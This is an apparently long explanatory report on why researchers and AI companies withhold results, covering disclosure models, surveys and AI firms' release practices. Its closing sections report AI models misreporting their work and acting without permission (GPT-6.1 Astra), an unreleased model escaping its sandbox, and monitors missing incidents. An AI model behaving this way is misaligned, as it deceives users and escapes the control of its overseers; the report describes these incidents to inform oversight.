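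The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose view Heesen disputes, thinks scientists lose by sharing their results. In his account, a project may fail altogether, and sharing raises the chance that someone completes it. Every scientist would be better off if all shared, but each does better by keeping quiet, so Strevens thinks science needs something like a social contract to enforce openness. Heesen accepts that allowing for failure is more realistic and leaves open whether his own result would still hold.

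The two accounts predict that different people will object when a scientist withholds a result. If Strevens is right, the complaints should come mainly from direct competitors, who have kept their side of the bargain. If Heesen is right, direct competitors benefit from the secrecy, and the loudest complaints should come from people on neighbouring projects who wanted to use the result. Heesen proposes this test but does not carry it out.

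Strevens and Heesen also disagree about how much the norm of sharing covers. Strevens includes raw data, details of methods and half-formed hypotheses, all of which earn little credit. Heesen replies that scientists seldom share such material, so there may be no norm to explain, and that anyone who wants it shared should give credit for it. This lack of sharing leaves a serious gap for an observer, because the details that make an experiment work may be more useful to a competitor than the published result.

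### Sharing changes who stays in the race

Boyer and Heesen assume that the competitors are committed to the project. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, let competitors join or leave at each stage. They find, in agreement with the two-stage model, that scientists are most likely to publish a partial result immediately when it is valuable relative to what comes next, when competitors are numerous or strong, and when their own resources are modest.

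Sharing partial results can also drive researchers away. In one of their examples, two microbiologists want to know how a bacterium moved from songbirds to poultry. Sequencing its genome is worth 60 units of credit, and working out the biochemical mechanism is worth 30 but costs more to start. If they publish the sequencing results, the weaker scientist drops out, because a three-in-eight chance of winning the remaining 30 units doesn't cover the cost of trying. If only the complete answer is publishable, both keep working to the end.

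Bergstrom and colleagues calculate the benefit to society as 51.03 with sharing and 55.28 without it, but those totals are hard to reproduce from the stated inputs. The complete answer arrives slightly sooner without sharing, after 2.31 units of time on average instead of 2.44, but keeping the second scientist at work appears to reduce the benefit by more than the earlier answer raises it. The example is better evidence that openness can slow a project than that it makes society worse off.

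They also cite a field experiment in computational biology by Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in which more people took part when the rules kept partial solutions private. This supports the claim about entry, but it doesn't show which rule produces answers faster, because participants who can't see each other's progress have to repeat each other's work.

Companies may disclose a result to persuade rivals to drop out. In Gill's (2004) model, in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a leading firm that reveals its progress signals its commitment to the project, which may persuade a follower to give up. But disclosure may also help the follower catch up. When competition in the final market is weak and development costs are moderate, the leader abandons projects with poor results, discloses promising results and generally hides very good ones, because those would help the follower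 too much. Someone who relied on such announcements would therefore generally miss the best results.

Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, consider two firms that do not know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that succeeds early discloses its success to secure the reward. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, because its rival has seen no sign of success and may soon conclude that the problem can't be solved. Silence about a problem that people are starting to abandon is therefore weak evidence that nobody has solved it.

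In most of these models, a bigger final prize favours secrecy. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for firms, and finds that strong prior-use rights can also favour secrecy. These rights let a company keep using an invention it had used secretly, even after someone else patents it. In terms of the two-stage model, they reduce what the holder loses when a rival independently makes the same discovery.

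### How often scientists hold results back

The best-known figures on delay come from a postal survey led by Blumenthal (1997). The researchers wrote to 3,394 life scientists at the 50 American universities that had received the most funding from the National Institutes of Health in 1993, and 2,167 replied. Of those, 410 said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The paper gives this as 19.8 percent, presumably of the people who answered that question. In answer to another question, 181, or 8.9 percent, said they had refused to share results with other university scientists.

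After adjusting for other characteristics, scientists who were commercialising their research had 3.15 times the odds of reporting a delay, which would raise a 15 percent chance to about 36 percent. Scientists with research ties to industry had 1.34 times the odds, which would raise a 15 percent chance to about 19 percent. The survey can't show that commercial work caused the delays, since scientists with more valuable findings may be more likely both to commercialise and to wait.

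The 19.8 percent is a share of scientists, not of findings, and it combines several motives for delay: applying for a patent, negotiating over one, settling who owned it, protecting a scientific lead, and slowing the spread of unwelcome results. A patent delay can end as soon as the scientist files the application. A delay to protect a lead, the only kind the two-stage model describes, may last as long as the lead does.

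In *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers* (2014), Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues asked 1,173 bioscientists at universities and public institutes in Germany and Britain how willing they were to share before publication, either by answering private requests or by presenting unpublished results openly. Those who saw more competition in their field were less willing to do either. So were those who thought patents mattered for their reputation, and they were especially reluctant to present results openly, which can destroy the right to a patent.

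Competition can hasten a paper's publication and still discourage researchers from discussing the work earlier, because a journal article secures credit and a conference talk may not. In the model that Haeussler and colleagues use, a competitor who builds on a talk acknowledges it only if enough other people might notice the borrowing. If only two researchers are working on the problem, the competitor never acknowledges it. The speaker gives up the lead and may get little in return, so a is small and the speaker does better to hide the result.

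Scientists sometimes refuse requests because meeting them is a burden, rather than for strategic reasons. Haeussler and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of academic geneticists by Campbell and colleagues as evidence that this burden is a major reason for refusals. Their own results fit this explanation, since scientists in larger teams were more willing to answer requests. But these scientists were less willing to present unpublished work openly, perhaps because they could get comments from their own colleagues.

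These surveys are old and cover only academics, and Blumenthal's dates from before preprints were common in biology. Hill and Stein's more recent survey of structural biologists found that most of them rarely or never shared results before publication, but it did not measure how long finished work went unpublished. None of these figures shows how often AI researchers or company employees delay publication.

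The evidence fits a limited version of Heesen's argument. Most of Blumenthal's respondents reported no long delay, which is consistent with credit usually rewarding prompt publication, though Strevens's social contract would predict the same. Commercially active scientists reported long delays more often, which suggests that openness weakens when money competes with credit. Heesen himself notes that whoever completes the last stage sometimes gets a disproportionate share of the recognition. Credit alone is therefore likely to be enough to encourage prompt publication when the steps are publishable and similarly rewarded, but not when the last one is rewarded far more than the rest.

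Companies are even further from Heesen's assumptions. In a paper summarised in LSE's *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023), Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue that commercial research differs from academic research and is often worse at producing knowledge. A company may still employ scientists who want to publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) studies the tension between employees with a "taste for science" and employers who lose part of their competitive advantage when those employees publish.

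### Employers and journals can cause delay too

Researchers sometimes have reason to hide good news from the people paying them. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a scientist developing a drug who sees a promising microscope reading. The employer would want to know about it, because good news is a reason to continue the project. But once the scientist expects to succeed, a smaller bonus is enough to keep them working. If reporting the reading would lead the employer to cut the bonus, the scientist does better by saying nothing.

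Li shows that an employer can achieve the best possible result with success bonuses that are set in advance and vary with the date, but not with what the scientist reports. Without such an arrangement, management may not know what its researchers have found. A government agency that relied on management for confidential notice would then not know either.

Rules meant to increase openness can delay publication. Several leading economics journals require authors to release their data with the first paper that uses it. *Open Access to Research Data* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2014) models a researcher whose dataset could support two papers. Releasing the data with the first paper would let a competitor write the second, so the researcher may hold the first until both are ready.

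Voluntary data sharing was rare enough to explain why the journals wanted a rule. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach report that, of 488 economics researchers sampled, 89 percent had no data section on their web pages and did not indicate where their data was available. Only 2 percent shared all their data.

### Which findings stay hidden longest

In the two-stage model, a hidden result stays hidden for an average of 1/(s + μ) months, until either the holder reaches the final result or the rival publishes the intermediate one. The table varies the size of the final prize and the rate at which the rival finds the intermediate result, while keeping a at 1 and both s and r at 0.1.

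| Rival's monthly rate (μ) | Final prize V = 1 | V = 6 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.1 | Published at once | 5 months | 5 months |
| 0.5 | Published at once | Published at once | 1.7 months |

The prize affects whether a team hides a result, but how long the result stays hidden depends only on how fast the team and its rival work. A result stays hidden longest when it is a step towards something else and no rival is close to finding it. If its rival is far behind, a team may hide even a step that is worth as much as the final result.

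Some findings are useful for many later projects, so no final result prompts the holder to publish. A better way of training AI models could be such a finding, since a company can use it for each new model. If the company never discloses it, and a rival has about a 2% chance of finding it each month, the secret lasts 50 months on average.

Secrecy need not shorten the warning if other teams can only copy the finding, but the observer still loses the chance to anticipate the final result. In five out of six cases in the top row of the table, the team holding back the intermediate result reaches the final one before its rival finds the intermediate one, and both results become public together. If the team had published the intermediate result immediately, an observer would have had an average of five months' notice before anyone reached the final one.

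## Sharing once progress stalls

A team that hides an intermediate result hopes to reach the final result before anyone else can use the intermediate one. If its work slows down, the team has less to gain from secrecy. The two-stage model from the previous section shows when the slowdown is enough to make the team publish.

In the original example, the intermediate result earned a credit of 1 and the final result was worth 6. The holder and its rival both worked at a rate of 0.1 a month, and hiding was worth 5 while publishing was worth 4. Suppose the holder then gets stuck and its rate, s, falls to 0.01, so it expects to need 100 months instead of ten. The holder should now publish, because publishing is worth 1 + 6 × 0.01/0.11, or about 1.5, and hiding is worth only about 1.1. Hiding is worth less because the rival is ten times as likely to find the intermediate result as the holder is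 to finish.

Most of that 1.5 is credit for the intermediate result, which the holder gets immediately even if it never finishes. Outside help is also worth more to a stalled team. If readers' comments raised the holder's rate by 0.01 a month, the value of publishing would rise by 0.14 for a team working at the original speed and by 0.45 for the stalled team, whose rate would double.

### How slow is slow enough?

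The earlier condition for hiding, V·s·r/(s + r) > a·μ, is equivalent to 1/s < V/(a·μ) − 1/r, where 1/s is the number of months the holder expects to need. The holder should publish once it expects to need more than V/(a·μ) − 1/r months. The table gives this threshold for a = 1 and r = 0.1.

| Rival's average time to find the intermediate result | Final prize V = 6 | V = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 30 months |
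| 10 months | 50 months | 190 months |
| 50 months | 290 months | 990 months |

If the rival is close to finding the intermediate result, even a modest slowdown can make publishing the better choice. But if the rival would need 50 months to find it, a team chasing a prize of 6 should stay quiet until it expects to need another 24 years. Discounting future rewards by 1 percent a month cuts this to about 14 years, which is still longer than most projects last. A stall therefore leads to prompt disclosure mainly when the team fears losing the credit it already has.

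Sometimes the whole field is stuck. If the rival's rate of finishing, r, also falls to 0.01, the threshold in the original example drops below zero, so the holder should publish however fast it is working. The holder loses little by sharing a result when nobody else can do much with it.

Other models support parts of this argument. In Haeussler and colleagues' model, researchers are more willing to present unfinished work when their chance of winning is low, because separate credit for partial progress matters only if someone else wins. Jiang, Thursby and Thursby (2012), in *Scientific Disclosure and the Faces of Competition*, simulated about four million combinations of conditions in which a researcher with a partial result could keep it secret, tell a trusted colleague or tell everyone. Researchers who were less capable than all their colleagues collaborated in 37 percent of cases, and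 more capable researchers in 4 percent.

But the weaker researchers were slightly less likely to tell the whole field. They did so in 83 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for the stronger ones, who have less to fear from competitors. These percentages depend on the conditions that Jiang and colleagues chose to simulate, and a weak researcher has not necessarily stopped advancing. Still, the simulation suggests that a team in difficulty has more reason to take on a partner, and that it would usually tell the whole field as well. The weaker researchers collaborated without telling the field in only 3 percent of cases.

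### What researchers say about sharing early

The largest survey on early sharing, *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (2018) by Jerry Thursby, Carolin Haeussler and colleagues, covered 7,103 active faculty members in nine fields. More than 67 percent had disclosed findings before publication, according to *Letting the Cat Out of the Bag*, a Georgia Tech press release about the survey. The share was highest among mathematicians (78 percent) and lowest among computer scientists (43 percent), with engineers at about 56 percent.

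The most common reason for sharing was to get feedback. Researchers also wanted to claim credit before another group did and to find collaborators. Those in "formulaic" fields such as mathematics were particularly likely to say they hoped to draw new people into the area or deter others from working on exactly the same problem. Differences in researchers' beliefs about their field's norms, competition and commercial ties were related to 70 percent of the variation between fields. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* adds that those who shared least were the most worried about being scooped.

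Early disclosure was often incomplete. Researchers withheld crucial results from public presentations, more often in some fields than in others, so a listener might learn what a team was working on but miss the step that made it succeed.

Marie Thursby, who co-wrote the survey, said in the press release that computer scientists and mathematicians often announce that they can't solve a problem because they want other people to enter the field and work on related problems. The survey partly supports this. Respondents in formulaic fields reported wanting to attract newcomers, but the survey doesn't show that they shared because they were stuck.

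That part seems to come from earlier interviews. In their 2012 paper, Jiang and colleagues, who include both Thursbys, describe informal conversations with scientists and cite mathematicians and computer scientists who publicised unsolved problems. They also suggest that researchers may do this without being stuck, because someone who starts a popular area gains a reputation as its leader even if somebody else solves the original problem. They had not finished simulating this case.

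The timing of disclosure doesn't fit stalled projects especially well either. About 40 percent of respondents typically disclosed when they were sure a result was valid but had not yet submitted a paper, and fewer than 7 percent did so at the earliest conceptual stage. So most of this early sharing seems to come from projects that were going well. According to Physics World, the survey covered studies that were later published, so it would miss projects that researchers presented at a conference and then abandoned.

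The low figure for computer science is also hard to reconcile with Thursby's remark. It may be low because respondents did not count posting an unsolved problem as disclosing a result, or because computer scientists publish quickly at conferences and so have less time to disclose anything beforehand.

### Rivals who joined forces

The Netflix Prize is a clearer example of teams sharing their work as their progress slowed. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reports that every team's progress slowed drastically after 8 percent, which led some rivals to seek partnerships. BellKor, a team that included scientists from AT&T Labs, had reached 9.44 percent by 2008. It joined with an Austrian team, BigChaos, and later with a Canadian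 one, Pragmatic Theory.

The merged team passed the target in June 2009 with a 10.05 percent improvement. Lathia (2009), in *Netflix Prize Nearly Finished?*, noted that researchers had just been discussing whether 10 percent was possible. The contest's rules then gave everyone else 30 days to respond. Dozens of trailing teams combined as The Ensemble and matched the leader's final score, but lost because they submitted 24 minutes later, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009).

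The first merger is a better example of sharing after progress stalls than the second. BellKor and its partners had been competing for the lead and were running out of ways to improve. The Ensemble's members were responding to a deadline and to a rival that had already reached the target, so they would have had reason to combine even if their own work had been speeding up. Teams also had a technical reason to merge, because the winning entry blended hundreds of algorithms and a team could gain accuracy by adding another team's.

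These teams were sharing with each other but not with the public. Outsiders could see from the leaderboard which teams had merged, but they learned little about the methods from that. A partnership between former rivals may be the only sign outsiders see that both had slowed down.

Open collaboration can help with a project that one person might struggle to finish. The mathematician Timothy Gowers started the first Polymath project by inviting anyone interested to use his blog to work together on an unsolved problem. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) reports that 27 mathematicians contributed more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem in 37 days. It attributes the speed to the fact that participants could see which ideas had failed, so nobody had to repeat them. Gowers set out to test open collaboration, though, so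 the project is evidence that outside help can be valuable, but not evidence that people ask for help because they are stuck.

Andrew Wiles did almost the opposite when he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years. He worked in secret for years and, according to Akcigit and Liu, released an old paper every six months to hide what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his proof, other mathematicians asked him to make the flawed version public, but he refused because someone else might have used it to finish first. He turned instead to a former student, Richard Taylor, who helped him repair the proof.

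Wiles had stalled, but a complete proof was worth far more to him than credit for an incomplete one. If the final prize is 100 times as valuable as the intermediate result, and the other values match the original example, the holder should stay quiet unless it expects to need at least another 990 months to finish. Bringing in a trusted colleague gave Wiles much of the benefit of publishing with little of the risk.

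### Prizes for partial progress

Contest organisers can encourage sharing by rewarding intermediate results. *Award Structure in Collaborative Contests* (Siderius and Mostagir, 2019) presents a preliminary model in which nobody voluntarily publishes partial progress if the only prize is for the final solution. If there are two stages, each with a prize, several outcomes are possible. In one of them, everyone works on the first stage, the first to succeed publishes immediately, and nobody then works on the second stage, even though the published result looks like a step towards something larger.

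In another outcome, researchers hold back their first-stage results and publish only on dates that everyone expects. A team might then publish in March because its field publishes then, whether its work is going well or badly.

Contestants who have no partial result tend to leave instead. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model competitors who don't know whether the first stage is possible. The longer they go without success, the more they doubt that it is, and eventually they quit. Their doubts grow faster if they can see that nobody else has succeeded either. Announcing that someone has passed the first stage shows the others that it can be done, but also that they are behind. In this model, an organiser can therefore do better by keeping progress secret for a while and then announcing it.

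### Dead ends and silent exits

A team that has stopped advancing may have found only that an approach doesn't work. It would get little or no credit for publishing that, so *a* in the two-stage model is close to zero. If publishing would also save its rivals from making the same mistake, the team has a reason not to publish.

Akcigit and Liu model two firms that start on a risky line of research and can switch to a safer, less valuable one. When one firm discovers that the risky line is a dead end, it secretly switches to the safe line, which it has to itself as long as its rival is still working on the risky one. Any prize on the safe line, however small, makes the firm strictly prefer silence. If there is no prize, hiding the dead end brings no strategic advantage.

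The secrecy is wasteful in two ways. The rival may spend years on an approach that has already failed elsewhere. Or it may hear nothing, wrongly conclude that an approach is hopeless, and abandon it when it would have worked. In the model, the less productive firm always gives up first. Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from both firms and use them to reward whoever reports a dead end. They point out that some academic fields already do something similar by publishing proofs that something is impossible.

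In Song and Zhao's model, a firm that never solves the first stage also leaves without its rival noticing. Late successes stay secret in that model too, so a stall across the whole field can lead a successful team to hide its result. A stall in the team's own work would instead push it to publish.

Surveys of academics confirm that negative results often go unreported. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, and 17.5 percent said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication, the most common questionable practice in the survey. *Transparency in conducting and reporting research* surveyed authors, reviewers and editors, and only 6 percent thought publishing null or negative results was prevalent in their field.

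These figures probably understate how much failed work goes unreported. Unlike a team that finishes a study with negative results, a team that abandons an approach after three discouraging weeks may have nothing to submit. Much of this silence can also be explained without strategic motives, because writing up a failure takes time and journals may not want it.

A stalled team is therefore most likely to publish when it has a positive result that others would credit and fears that a rival will soon find the same thing. It is more likely to drop the work quietly if it has only a failure, or if its partial result would help competitors do what it plans to do next. Companies will often be in the second position, because a laboratory that has spent heavily on a training method that doesn't work gains little by telling its competitors to avoid it.

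### How the pattern could be tested

There is little direct evidence that stalled teams share more. The models assume that researchers respond to incentives, Thursby and colleagues did not measure whether projects had slowed down, and the Netflix Prize was a single contest with unusual rules. None of this work follows many teams from the moment their progress slows to see what they do with their results.

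A proper test would match dated records of private progress, such as laboratory notebooks, internal experiment logs or contest submissions, to the dates of talks, papers and mergers. It would also have to include projects that never produced a paper. Even then, a simple comparison could mislead, because teams often stop working on a problem after they publish, and this would look like a stall that led them to publish.

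Researchers could avoid this problem by studying interruptions unrelated to the science, such as the departure of a key colleague or the failure of an expensive instrument. These slow one team down but leave its rivals and the value of its result unchanged, as lowering s does in the model. If affected teams then disclosed their partial results sooner than similar teams that had no interruption, that would be real evidence for the argument. Online contests might be the easiest place to start, since organisers can see every team's scores over time.

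### Reading a paper from a team that has moved on

This matters to observers mainly because researchers may no longer expect the work they publish to put them ahead. They may have found the next step too difficult, or they may have discovered a better approach and stopped caring whether anyone copies the old one. The paper could look much the same in both cases, but the first suggests that the capability is further away than it seems and the second that it is closer.

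A stalled team's paper can also restart the work elsewhere. In the example at the start of this section, once the holder publishes, its rival is ten times as likely to reach the final result first. An observer who follows only the first team's later work could easily miss the team that finishes it.

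## What AI companies publish and what they keep inside

An academic team can publish a new result or withhold it. An AI company has more options, because it can sell access to a model without explaining how the model was trained, or describe a model that nobody outside the company can use.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, an early text-generating model, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November. By contrast, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, paying customers could use the model at once, but the technical report left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety.

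The GPT-2 paper came out nine months before the largest version of the model became available, and it explained how to build a model like it. GPT-4's customers could test the model from the day it was released, but outsiders had to guess what a rival would need to match it.

Google kept publishing its methods for longer. In 2017 its researchers published a paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone could use it, including OpenAI. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made it harder to publish research. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report on a six-month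 embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

Such an embargo puts priority at little risk if rivals are unlikely to find the same thing. A rival that would publish the result at a rate of 0.02 a month has an 11 percent chance of doing so within six months. At a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance is 45 percent. The embargo covers only some DeepMind papers, so an observer can't assume that the findings in each one are at least six months old. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports that researchers need several approvals, which presumably take longer for some papers than for others.

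DeepMind also reportedly decided which papers to publish based on their findings. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, DeepMind's published comparisons make its models look better than its full set of results would, and an observer can't correct for this bias just by allowing for a publication delay of a few months.

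A broader measurement suggests that DeepMind was not alone. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from revised questions and the addition of new companies.

### Four things a company can withhold

Companies can decide separately whether to disclose a training method, a model's capability scores, the model's existence and the results it has produced, and each disclosure benefits different people.

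| What the company could disclose | Who gains if it does | Who gains if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Rivals; researchers who want to publish; people suing over training data | The company and its investors, while the method gives them a lead |
| Capability scores | Customers; outside safety researchers; investors, if the scores are good | The company, if the scores are poor or alarming |
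| Existence of a model | Investors and potential recruits; rivals, who learn what is possible | The company, if customers would put off buying its current product |
| Results from a model | Other scientists; the company's reputation | The company, if it can use the result; the public, if attackers could |

Companies are least likely to disclose their training methods, because rivals gain most from them and customers don't need them. The main pressure to publish comes from their own researchers, who may want a public record of their work and may leave if they can't have one. The risk of lawsuits discourages publication. A paper that lists training data could help writers sue for copyright infringement, and a dated test showing that a company knew about a danger could become evidence if somebody gets hurt. Even if the company keeps such records private, a court may later order it to hand them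 over.

Results are easier to publish than models or training methods. In the mathematical races of 2026, companies released complete proofs but kept the models and methods behind them private, though a company may treat a result in cryptography differently. In *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A mathematician at Anthropic presented the proof with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. Anyone who reads about the proof learns that the model exists and can do mathematics at least that hard, but not how well it can attack a computer network.

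### What companies publish about a released model

Capability scores usually appear in a system card or model card, a document that describes how a company tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and reports that none reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. These ratings are quite informative to an observer, since a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate how much its product could help someone make a weapon. But the card is dated 9 July 2026, the day the models went on general sale.

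Companies sometimes publish model cards late or not at all. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would report on every significant new public model, but the promise set no explicit deadline, so Google may not have broken it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter, who compared the practice to selling a car first and looking into its safety afterwards. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, August 2025) reports that British lawmakers also complained.

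A missing card matters less once the model is on sale, because outsiders can run their own tests, though these may take weeks.

A card can also be too vague to use. Transformer cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's biological risk tests for an earlier model, o1-preview, and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. In the same article, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them. That would separate disclosure from the product launch and add more warning time than any other change.

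Companies have sometimes warned of a capability before they had it. Transformer reports that Google expected Gemini might reach a "critical capability level" in cybersecurity within a few months. If a forecast like this turns out to be right, it gives observers more time than immediate disclosure would.

OpenAI has since offered a more general measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company decided to publish how its perplexity scores have changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A company can publish such a curve without revealing much about its methods, and if the curve included internal models, observers could see when progress sped up. They could not tell from it which skills had improved, because a small gain in predicting text might come with a large gain in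 hacking, or with none.

### How long models stay inside

Outsiders have no common set of scores for internal models, so they can't tell how much better those models are than public ones. They can measure how long a company takes to release a model, at least from the date it first mentions the model.

| Model | First public word | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
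| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Still months away on 28 August 2025 | More than a month |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Still limited to partners in June 2026 | About 2 months or more |
| GPT-5.6 | By 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 18 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 16 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | Cancelled | – |

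OpenAI's olympiad model is the clearest case of a company announcing a capability well before releasing it in a product. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It launched GPT-5 in early August, but AI Frontiers reported at the end of that month that the olympiad model would not be available for months, so customers using OpenAI's newest product did not have its best model for mathematics. The hidden period had still ended in July, because the announcement made the capability public.

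In their AI Frontiers article, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney call such models the "hidden frontier". They approve of companies taking the time they need for safety tests, but worry that companies will keep the models that speed up AI research to themselves. Google was already generating over a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Acharya and Delaney expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as AI gets better at research, and think companies may never release some systems.

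The two gaps of about two weeks in the summer of 2026 don't necessarily contradict them, because they are counted from the company's first public statement about each model, which may have been in use internally for months by then. GPT-4 is one of the few models for which OpenAI has given an earlier date. It finished training in August 2022, seven months before its launch, and OpenAI disclosed little about its abilities in between. The table also leaves out every model that no company has mentioned, which would include the most secret ones. For both reasons, it can't show whether the hidden frontier is growing.

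The reasons for the gaps also differ. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a "small group of trusted partners" because the US government asked it to delay the wider release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government was reportedly concerned about cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* describes this preview as a chance to assess the model's capabilities before the public launch.

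Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release to the public. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how access began with a dozen founding partners in April, expanded to about 40 more organisations, and then grew to 150 in June. These partners could use the model to protect their own software while most people still had no access.

When one company withholds a model, others can still release similar ones. While Anthropic was still limiting who could use Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, relying on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes it as similar to Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks,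 if slightly worse. The number of months Anthropic held Mythos back was therefore a poor guide to how long the public would wait for similar abilities.

### Holding a model back for safety

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes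 using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

Postponing a model's launch may well protect the public from the model, but it can also leave the public knowing less, because companies tend to publish test results at launch. Suppose a company discovers a capability in January and plans to publish the scores when it launches the model in June. If it postpones both until December, the capability stays hidden for eleven months instead of five, whether the company was fixing a safety problem or using the model to get ahead of its competitors. If a rival independently develops the same capability in October, someone who relies on public announcements would have had four months' warning under the original plan, but now learns of the capability two months after the rival has it.

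The motive does affect what a company can say in the meantime without harming its interests. A company that is holding back a model for profit may not want competitors to know it exists. One that is holding it back for safety can usually say so, and may look responsible for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety rules. That was 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also named GPT-6.1 Astra and explained its faults instead of quietly dropping it, though the cancellation might have been hard to hide after the company had planned an October launch.

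Cancelling a product does not remove the capability. OpenAI still has whatever it learned from training GPT-6.1 Astra, and according to Zeff, it expects its future models to be more capable. A company that normally writes system cards only for releases may never write one for a cancelled model.

By November, some employees doubted that their companies could safely release their best models at all. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, and said researchers had struggled to contain or control the models in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

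These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Some of them fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But there are many of them, they come from both companies, and neither company contradicted the main point in its reply. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

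The spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were behind that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running models that a company does not fully trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for models in research, in internal use and on public release.

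If the companies kept their best models internal permanently, launches would no longer prompt them to publish those models' scores. Mills says one option under discussion is for the companies to keep the models but let outsiders benefit from them through products for business, science and mathematics. Observers would then see what the models produced for customers and would have to infer the models' other capabilities from that.

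### When AI agents do the research

A company's published list of incidents is likely to be incomplete even when the company reports everything it finds, because its monitoring can miss some. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaviour by AI systems, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of the samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents.

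Scientific findings could go unreported now that AI agents carry out research with little supervision. A human scientist who makes a discovery knows about it and can choose whom to tell, but if an agent makes the discovery, the company may learn of it only from the agent's report.

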